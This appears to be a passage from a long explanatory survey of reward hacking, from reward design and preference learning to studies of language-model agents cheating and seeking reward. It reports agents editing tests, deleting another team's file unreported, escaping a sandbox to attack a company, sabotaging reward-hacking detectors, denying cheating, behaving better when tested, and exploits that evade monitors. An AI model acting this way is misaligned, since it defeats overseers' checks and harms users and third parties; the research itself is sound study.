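Sometimes no penalty weight lets the agent improve on a trusted policy without also letting it hack the reward. Suppose the trusted policy earns a proxy reward of 10. A better policy earns 12 at a distance of 1 from the trusted one, and a hack earns 20 at a distance of 3. The better policy beats the trusted one only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 2, but it beats the hack only if the penalty is above 4. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a suitable weight in several grid worlds, training ten sets of policies in each, and in many cases found none. In those cases, a large enough penalty can still prevent hacking, but it also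 prevents the improvement.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against an adversary instead. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the trusted policy. For each policy the agent tries, they work out which of these rewards would make it look worst, and the agent learns to do as well as possible under that one. This leads to a different bound, in the same units as before:

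gain in true reward ≥ r × gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy reward)²)

When r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the new bound guarantees an improvement of 0.8, up from 0.5 under the old bound. When χ² is 4, the guaranteed improvement is −0.24, almost the same as before. The new bound is never weaker than the old one, but it helps most when the agent has stayed close to the trusted policy.

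In five environments, the method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. It directly maximises worst-case return, so the more informative result is that its average returns were also higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, a variant of the method gives the weights of the worst-case reward, which show the designer where her policy is most vulnerable. She still needs a value for r, and the adversary can assign arbitrarily low reward to anything the trusted policy never does.

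### Treating the written reward as evidence

All these methods keep the proxy as the thing to optimise and limit the damage. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat it as a clue to what the designer wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training)

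β sets how reliably she picks good proxies. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the proxy to the true reward.

Suppose a designer can write a reward for speed or a reward for gentle handling, and she writes the one for speed. If she cares mainly about speed, the behaviour produced by the speed reward is worth 10 to her and the behaviour produced by the gentle-handling reward is worth 8. If she cares mainly about avoiding breakages, those values are 5 and 9. With β at 1, she would write the speed reward with probability 88% in the first case and 2% in the second. An agent that initially considered the two cases equally likely should now be 98% sure that she cares mainly about speed.

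The method is most useful when something was missing from training. Suppose the robot moves to a building with a patch of red floor, which the training building did not have. The written reward gives red floor a value of 0, but any other value would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the 0 is no evidence of what she wants. If crossing the patch could be worth 5, 0 or −5 with equal probability, its average value is still 0. An agent that maximises the average will cross to save a few steps, while a cautious agent will go round.

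*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that inverse reward design makes agents cautious in unfamiliar situations and that it reduced reward hacking in the original experiments. Cautious agents also avoid harmless things, and the survey describes systems that address this by asking the designer about the states they are least sure of. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method that lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment instead of finding one that works in all of them. The program then infers the true reward from the whole set.

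The weak point is the assumption that the written reward works well in training, which *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states explicitly. This is reasonable when a designer has tested her reward and watched the agent behave sensibly before moving it somewhere new. In the boat race, however, the agent failed in the same game for which the researchers had chosen the reward. An agent that made this assumption would infer that circling the lagoon was close to what they wanted.

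## Rewards in the training of language models

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each token is an action, and the state is all the text so far, including the user's request. The reward usually arrives once, after the last token. Because the state contains the whole history, a reward for the finished answer is always Markov, so the designer does not need to augment the state, and the hard part is deciding how much reward the answer should get.

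Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to every request, so developers use reward models and automatic checks instead. A reward model is a neural network fitted to people's judgements of answers. An automatic check might run tests on a piece of code or compare a final answer with a known one. Both are proxies in the sense of the previous section. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code.

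### Fitting a reward to people's choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called annotators see a request with two answers and choose the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(an annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers either one is 50%, and if their scores differ by 0.69, the probability for the higher-scoring answer is about two thirds. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

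Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, cite a 2024 result that when annotators disagree, the best-fitting scores rank answers by their Borda count, which amounts to the average share of comparisons that each answer wins. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Answer B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest score even though most annotators prefer A to B. Without the comparisons involving C, A would score highest.

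### Disagreement that no score can fit

Scores can sometimes reproduce the direction of each majority preference, but not when the majorities form a cycle. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Each annotator has a consistent ranking, but the pooled preference violates transitivity, one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

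To match these proportions, r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would each have to be 0.69, which adds up to 2.08. But the three differences always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The best-fitting reward model therefore gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for each pair.

Dong and colleagues study how this problem depends on what the reward model can distinguish. A typical reward model converts an answer into a list of features, called an embedding, and computes the score from those features. Suppose only A and C contain a worked example, and only B and C are friendly in tone. A reward model that detects only worked examples has to give A and C the same score. One that detects both features can score all three separately, but no set of scores can match the cycle of preferences.

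The usual training loss measures how badly the predicted probabilities fit the choices. Dong and colleagues prove that its excess over the lowest possible loss is exactly the sum of two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same, and the agreement cost arises when no set of scores can fit the preferences that remain visible. Here are both for the three answers, averaged over the comparisons and using the best scores in each case.

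| Features detected | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Worked example and tone | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Detecting tone turns all of the embedding loss into agreement cost, so the total error stays the same. More generally, Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on these two parts of the error, and the bounds move in opposite directions as features are added. They also measured both parts on artificial data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. As features were added, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

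They conclude that a richer embedding can make a reward model worse, which seems too strong a claim about the best possible fit. If a new feature only splits groups of answers that used to look identical, the reward model can still give both halves the old score, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise unless something else restricts the scores. The theorem does restrict them, by limiting how far apart two answers' scores can be, and the way the scores were fitted may explain the experiments. It is safer to conclude that a larger reward model cannot remove the loss caused by the cycles. The same holds for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

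### Ratings that reward agreement

People judging answers can also agree with each other and still favour the wrong one. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In its account of the episode, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that the new reward and the other changes had together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

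For example, suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while users rate them 5 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 6.6. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8. The best policy switches from frank to flattering once the weight on ratings passes one third, even though the ratings stay the same.

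OpenAI's standard tests did not catch the problem. People in a pre-release trial seemed to like the update, as one would expect if the trial measured something close to the reward. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring encourages guessing

Automatic checks don't reward flattery, and they take little enough computation to run on millions of answers. For a mathematics problem with a known solution, the usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p therefore has an expected reward of p if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever p is above 0.

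Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100, each with four options. It scores 60 if it leaves the rest blank and about 70 if it guesses. Reinforcement learning rewards the guesses that happen to be right, so the model learns to guess confidently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this is one reason models state falsehoods, and that most of the benchmarks used to compare models also reward guessing.

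They propose subtracting points for errors. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the expected reward for answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

which is positive only when p is above 75%. The model that guessed on 40 questions would now score 60 + 10 − 90 = −20, so it does better to leave them blank. The designer can choose any threshold this way. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 does so above 90%.

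The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. A wrong guess at a crossword clue does little harm, while a wrong drug dose could kill someone. Kalai and his co-authors therefore suggest stating the threshold in the instructions for each question, so that one model can learn to be bold or cautious as required. A wrong answer given with 76% confidence still receives the same penalty as one given with 99%.

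### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another way is to have the model state its confidence along with its answer and to reward it for getting both right. Mehul Damani and colleagues do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), using the Brier score, which meteorologists developed to judge weather forecasts. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

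c − (q − c)²

Suppose the answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence of q. The expected reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q², and its slope with respect to q is 2(p − q). The reward is therefore highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the actual probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 70%, the average reward is 0.49 when the model states 70%, 0.45 when it states 50%, and 0.40 when it states 100%.

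With q equal to p, the expected reward simplifies to p². This rises with p, so the reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, c, it would not, because a model could avoid any Brier penalty and get the maximum reward by answering every question with nonsense and reporting 0% confidence.

Some other scoring rules that encourage honest confidence have the same problem even when the first term is present. One example replaces the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one, ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right then has an expected reward of about −0.31, while nonsense with 0% confidence gets 0.

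Damani and colleagues trained a fairly small language model on mathematics and on questions that require facts from several documents. Training with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward made the model's stated confidence less accurate. Adding the Brier term made it much more accurate without reducing the share of correct answers, and the improvement carried over to kinds of question not included in the training.

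In all these rules, "correct" means the check accepted the answer. If a program passes its tests but doesn't work, the reward trains the model to be confident in it.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Tests cover only some of what a program should do, and an agent that can edit files or run commands may be able to access the tests. NIST, the American standards agency, notes that developers began to encounter reward hacking in language models as they adopted reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development. It also warns evaluators about such loopholes, because a model that exploits one appears more capable than it is.

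In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, reported that o3, then a leading OpenAI model, had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rates differed probably because the agent could see the scoring code in the research tasks. When asked about such behaviour, o3 answered that it was not what the user wanted, so misunderstanding the task does not explain the cheating.

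Reinforcement learning itself seems to contribute to cheating. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The 13 models tested took these shortcuts at rates ranging from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of two closely related DeepSeek models, the one trained with more reinforcement learning had a much higher rate. But the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't make cheating inevitable.

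Cheating rates can be far higher on other tasks. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, reading all 1,518 records. With the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so judging them by the pass rate alone would overestimate their skill by more than half.

Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating overall but did not eliminate it. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still got some passes by cheating, and in four cases an instruction against cheating led to more of it.

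Britain's AI Security Institute also found that all five leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Most did not admit it when asked, so a developer cannot rely on asking an agent whether it followed the rules.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

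### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

A study released on November 21, 2025 suggests that when a language model cheats on coding exercises, the damage can go beyond bad code. CyberScoop reports that 21 people from Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, worked on the study.

The researchers took a pretrained model, which had learned only to predict text, and trained it further on documents describing ways to exploit coding tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and knew to be exploitable. The model learned from the documents that exploits existed, but it was in the environments that it was rewarded for using them.

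Once the model began to exploit the tasks regularly, its scores worsened on all six of the researchers' measures of misconduct, although the training had not rewarded any of the behavior they measured. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken that code in 12% of runs. When asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in half of its answers, planning to appear better behaved than it was. A comparison run that used the same environments but discouraged exploitation did not show this change.

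Further training on human feedback fixed only part of the problem. The model behaved well in ordinary conversations, which resembled the training examples, but still misbehaved when working as an agent. This matches the weakness of a reward model fitted to chat answers, which provides no evidence about situations annotators never saw.

Changing the training instructions worked better. The researchers added a line stating that exploiting the tasks was acceptable in this setting. The model then exploited them in more than 99% of runs, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The Decoder reports that strict instructions against exploitation made sabotage and lying more likely.

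The likely explanation is that the reward teaches something different in each case. A model rewarded for breaking an instruction learns that breaking instructions earns reward, a lesson it can apply anywhere, whereas a model that has permission learns only how to exploit the task. Kouremetis found that instructions against cheating usually reduced it, but his models were being tested and received no reward for disobeying. A developer who wants to forbid cheating during training therefore has to make sure that cheating isn't rewarded.

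Permitting a model to exploit its training exercises limits the spread of misconduct but does not teach the original task, since a model that exploits almost every exercise has not learned to write working code. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misconduct, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

### Cheating that agents learn from each other

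Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work, without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, which could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated.

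Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

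For a developer who runs teams of agents, rejecting a bad submission is therefore not enough if the other agents can still read it. Removing it from the shared record seems the obvious precaution.

### Separating the cheating from the rest of the learning

Developers often add a monitor to training, usually another language model, that reads each run and flags cheating. They then reduce the reward for flagged runs. This makes the monitor part of the reward, so the agent can exploit the monitor's errors too.

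Suppose a successful run earns 1, a failed run earns 0 and a run that a monitor flags for cheating earns −1. An honest attempt succeeds half the time, so it earns 0.5 on average. A crude exploit always passes the tests, but the monitor catches it 90% of the time, so it earns −0.8 on average. If the monitor catches a subtler exploit only 20% of the time, that exploit earns 0.6 on average and becomes the best policy. Training with this penalty therefore eliminates the exploit that the monitor usually catches and favours the one it usually misses.

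Hu, Ward and colleagues took a different approach in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in October 2026. Their method, GRAFT, lets the model learn from flagged runs but confines that learning to a separate set of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They delete those parameters after training.

Deleting the parameters prevented exploits that the monitor had flagged and some that it could not detect. A plausible reason is that different exploits require the model to learn many of the same things, so most of the cheating, flagged or not, is learned in the separate parameters. The agent also gains nothing by hiding from the monitor, because a flag no longer lowers its reward. Hu and colleagues found that the model still learned the intended task. They tested the method only on small models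 with simple monitors, so its effect on a leading model is unknown.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

News reports in early December 2026 said the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that evaluates AI models. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others that Faisal reports.

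| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

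The test's broad definition of cheating includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

The differences at the top of the table are small. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%, so the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models amounts to less than one scenario. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these models and the bottom two is far too large to be due to chance. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

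Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's test, but their cheating rates differed on an unfinished benchmark whose environments tempt agents to cheat. The LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) reports rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Some of Fable 5.2's cheating was hard to spot, because the model had misreported the numbers in its own solutions, and at first the grader's correct verdicts looked like mistakes.

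In one of these environments, peralice added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work. If they hold up, a model may cheat less when it recognises a test than in ordinary use, and a low cheating rate on a public benchmark would be weaker evidence of honest work.

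## Whether a trained agent pursues the reward itself

Training strengthens behaviour that earned reward, but the trained agent does not necessarily have reward as its goal. People often assume that the first claim implies the second. If Claude Fable 5.2 cheats less when it learns that a task is part of a benchmark, its behaviour depends partly on who it thinks is judging. One explanation is that training gave the model the goal of getting reward.

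The claim that reward strengthens behavior describes only the learning algorithm. At the fork, the algorithm left the agent with a high probability of walking, and that probability contains no reference to reward. If the designer stopped giving rewards and switched off learning, the agent would go on walking. To show that an agent pursues reward, we need separate evidence about what guides its choices.

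An agent is reward-seeking if it acts on what it believes will be rewarded rather than on what it was asked to do. An agent can hack its reward without being reward-seeking. The boat that circled the lagoon had no concept of a score, and a language model could learn a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without considering who grades them.

### Different aims that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats training as a selection process in which an aim gains influence over an agent's behaviour if it leads to actions that training rewards. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. At least three kinds of aim could lead this agent to get the maximum reward.

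| Aim | Why it earns full reward in training | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The agent does whatever it expects to score well | It probably keeps doing what it expects a grader to favour |
| A long-term goal of its own | Scoring well lets the agent keep its influence | It tries to gain lasting power |
| A mixture of narrower motives and habits | Each one suits part of the training | It depends on the mixture, and may be much like training |

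Researchers call an agent with the second kind of aim a schemer. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that almost identical behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes later. It adds that the theory omits an important influence, an AI's own reflection on its aims.

Developers can distinguish some of these aims experimentally by credibly offering an agent high reward for something harmful. A reward-seeking agent would accept, even if it knew that the developers would then try to remove this tendency, while an agent that mainly wants to keep its influence would refuse.

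The designer's intended aim is missing from the table because an agent with that aim earns full reward only if the reward has no flaws. Suppose one of ten tests is faulty and demands a wrong output. An agent that aims to write correct code passes nine tests, while a reward-seeking agent passes all ten. The intended aim may still survive, since training rarely reaches the policy with the highest reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without trying some of the exploits that their rewards would have favoured.

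### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward has no flaws. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

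They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one that was rewarded. Unlike the boat, which earned a high return under a bad reward, this agent earned a low return under a reward that described the task correctly, so a better specification would not have helped. In the training levels, "go to the coin" and "go to the end" always had the same return, so the reward could not favour either.

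Changing the training levels did help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Someone looking only at the agent's success rate could have missed the problem, since a character running right often touches the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that ignored it.

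Langosco and colleagues also checked whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet its critic's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to that estimate. The agent's policy and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, with the policy moving right and the critic valuing reaching the wall.

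In another experiment, an agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The reward fitted both goals, "find yellow things" and "find lines", so the learning algorithm and network determined which one the agent learned. A third agent was rewarded for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

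These agents were not pursuing reward either. An agent that pursued reward, and had learned that it came from the coin, would have gone back for the coin. But these agents were small networks trained only on their games, with no evident way to form a concept of reward, so they are weak evidence about a model trained on reinforcement learning textbooks.

### Turner's argument that reward need not become the goal

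In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that agents trained by policy-gradient methods such as PPO will not generally come to care mainly about reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations the robot's network is running at that moment, which are about rubbish, bins and arm movements. The robot may later discover that the button produces reward, but its choices still come from computations about rubbish, which give it no reason to press the button. They may even give it a reason not to, since pressing would train it to press again and leave the rubbish on the floor.

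Training selects for reward, but Turner argues that this does not show it will produce agents that want reward, because selection favours everything that accompanies reward just as strongly. If the robot always worked in a blue room, a desire for blue walls would fit its training as well as a desire for reward. Likewise, evolution selected for reproduction but produced animals with other drives.

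Some algorithms are proven to eventually find the policy with the highest return, but the proof assumes that the agent tries every option often enough. It therefore doesn't guarantee that a robot that avoids the button will learn to pursue it. Turner compares the robot to a person who would learn to travel across the world for cocaine if they tried it, because the drug is highly rewarding. People can avoid addiction by never trying the drug, and a capable robot could likewise avoid pressing the button.

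Turner also concludes that a reward function is better understood as a schedule for strengthening computations than as a statement of what is good. Abel and Ho instead treat reward as a notation for a preference. The two views seem compatible, since a designer can express a preference as rewards, which an algorithm then uses to strengthen computations. Shaping rewards fit Turner's description better, because the designer doesn't value these bonuses for their own sake.

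The argument is weaker for language models because it relied partly on the agent not thinking about reward early in training, when its main goals form. A language model has already read about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about them from the start. Turner accepted this in 2025 and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. Turner still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a system that mainly pursues its reward signal, and cites an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials where it had the opportunity.

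### Why a capable agent might aim at reward

The main argument for expecting a trained agent to pursue reward is that doing so works in every training task. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task. Training reinforces a habit that suits one kind only on that kind, but it can reinforce "work out what the grader checks and do that" on all 100. This strategy also works the first time the model meets a new kind of task. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorising passages. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal and that an agent pursuing it needs no extra reasoning about why scoring well is useful.

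If the reward and the intended task always coincide, Turner is right that selection favours an agent that pursues the task as much as one that pursues the reward. Where they differ, as with the faulty test, selection favours the agent that pursues the reward. But reward-seeking isn't inevitable, because a developer may use only a handful of graders, and an agent with a separate habit for each could then earn nearly as much.

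The two arguments lead to different predictions about how a model will behave if its beliefs about its grader change but its task stays the same. A model that pursues the task should behave almost as before, while a reward-seeking model should adjust its behaviour to fit the new belief. If reinforcement learning causes the reward-seeking, this effect should grow as training continues.

### Changing what o3 believes about its grader

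OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested these predictions in a study published in July 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a test or a monitor.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt sometimes reveals reward-seeking. In an example from OpenAI's blog summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. But capable models often detect that such a set-up is a test and behave as the testers appear to want.

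Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on about 4,600 invented articles, memos and textbooks for each belief. These documents described what someone preferred but never showed an AI acting on that preference, so the models could not simply copy the behaviour.

Changing one belief was not enough. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite conflicts. For one copy, the grader preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users preferred ordinary loops. For the other copy, these preferences were the other way round. The measure is

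grader gap = share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share using comprehensions when users prefer them

If the shares are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. Either style can solve the task, so a gap shows whose preference the model follows rather than how well it does the task.

They applied this to four checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from an o3 run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three choices of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This required 36 retrained models per checkpoint, which they ran on 14 sets of coding tasks.

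On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three other authorities. The gaps in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but mixed on two of the other main sets.

The promise task also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could not finish the job without it. In one condition, the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other condition swapped the grader's and leadership's preferences. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its promise.

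| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task hardly changed its behaviour. But believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its word, even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

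### Checks and objections

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority each time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

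They also tested two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding exercises. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to cheat that way.

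Højmark and colleagues separately examined several alternative explanations, including longer reasoning and the possibility that later checkpoints absorb or recall the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for the results. The small gaps between the other authorities don't rule out the memory explanation, because a model with a constant preference for the grader and an improving memory would produce the same pattern.

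A commenter on the LessWrong post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* pointed out that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, which might have made them side with OpenAI's leadership. The commenter also noted that a leadership policy on quotation marks is an odd thing to believe in. The second point seems a fair criticism of the style tests, but it is much more plausible for leadership to demand honesty. Safety training also may not be enough, since the original gpt-oss-120b had received it and still favoured the grader.

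The reader also noted that the study did not examine the models' internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic, which monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Such awareness does not show that the model was trying to please its grader.

The evidence of growth comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and training extensively to get reliable results, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the training had failed to instill the beliefs. One of the researchers expects that more capable models may recognize that the documents are false.

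The study does not settle whether the late checkpoint valued reward for its own sake, because its definition also covers an agent that pleases the grader for another purpose. Turner's claim that reinforcement learning does not by definition produce reward maximisers still stands. But the late checkpoint's honesty depended so heavily on its beliefs about the grader that concern for the task alone cannot explain it.

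### What the choice of reward can settle

A reward function determines which behaviour training strengthens in the situations the agent encounters, so correcting a faulty reward both prevents a particular exploit and removes an advantage that reward-seeking has over the intended aim. The results for Redwood's models suggest that rewarding exploits can make a model more reward-seeking in general.

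The training situations determine which other aims would earn the same reward. A designer can ask what else is always true when the agent is rewarded, and then vary it. For example, if a trading agent's training data covers only years when share prices rose, an agent that aims simply to hold shares may earn nearly as much reward as one that aims to judge when to hold them. Adding years when prices fell would widen the difference between their rewards without changing the log-return reward function.

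Varying the training situations is less useful against reward-seeking. An agent that runs to the right loses reward when the coin moves, but one that correctly predicts what the grader will reward goes to the coin wherever it is. Penalising misconduct may only teach such an agent where misconduct gets caught. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend checking models for reward-seeking throughout training.

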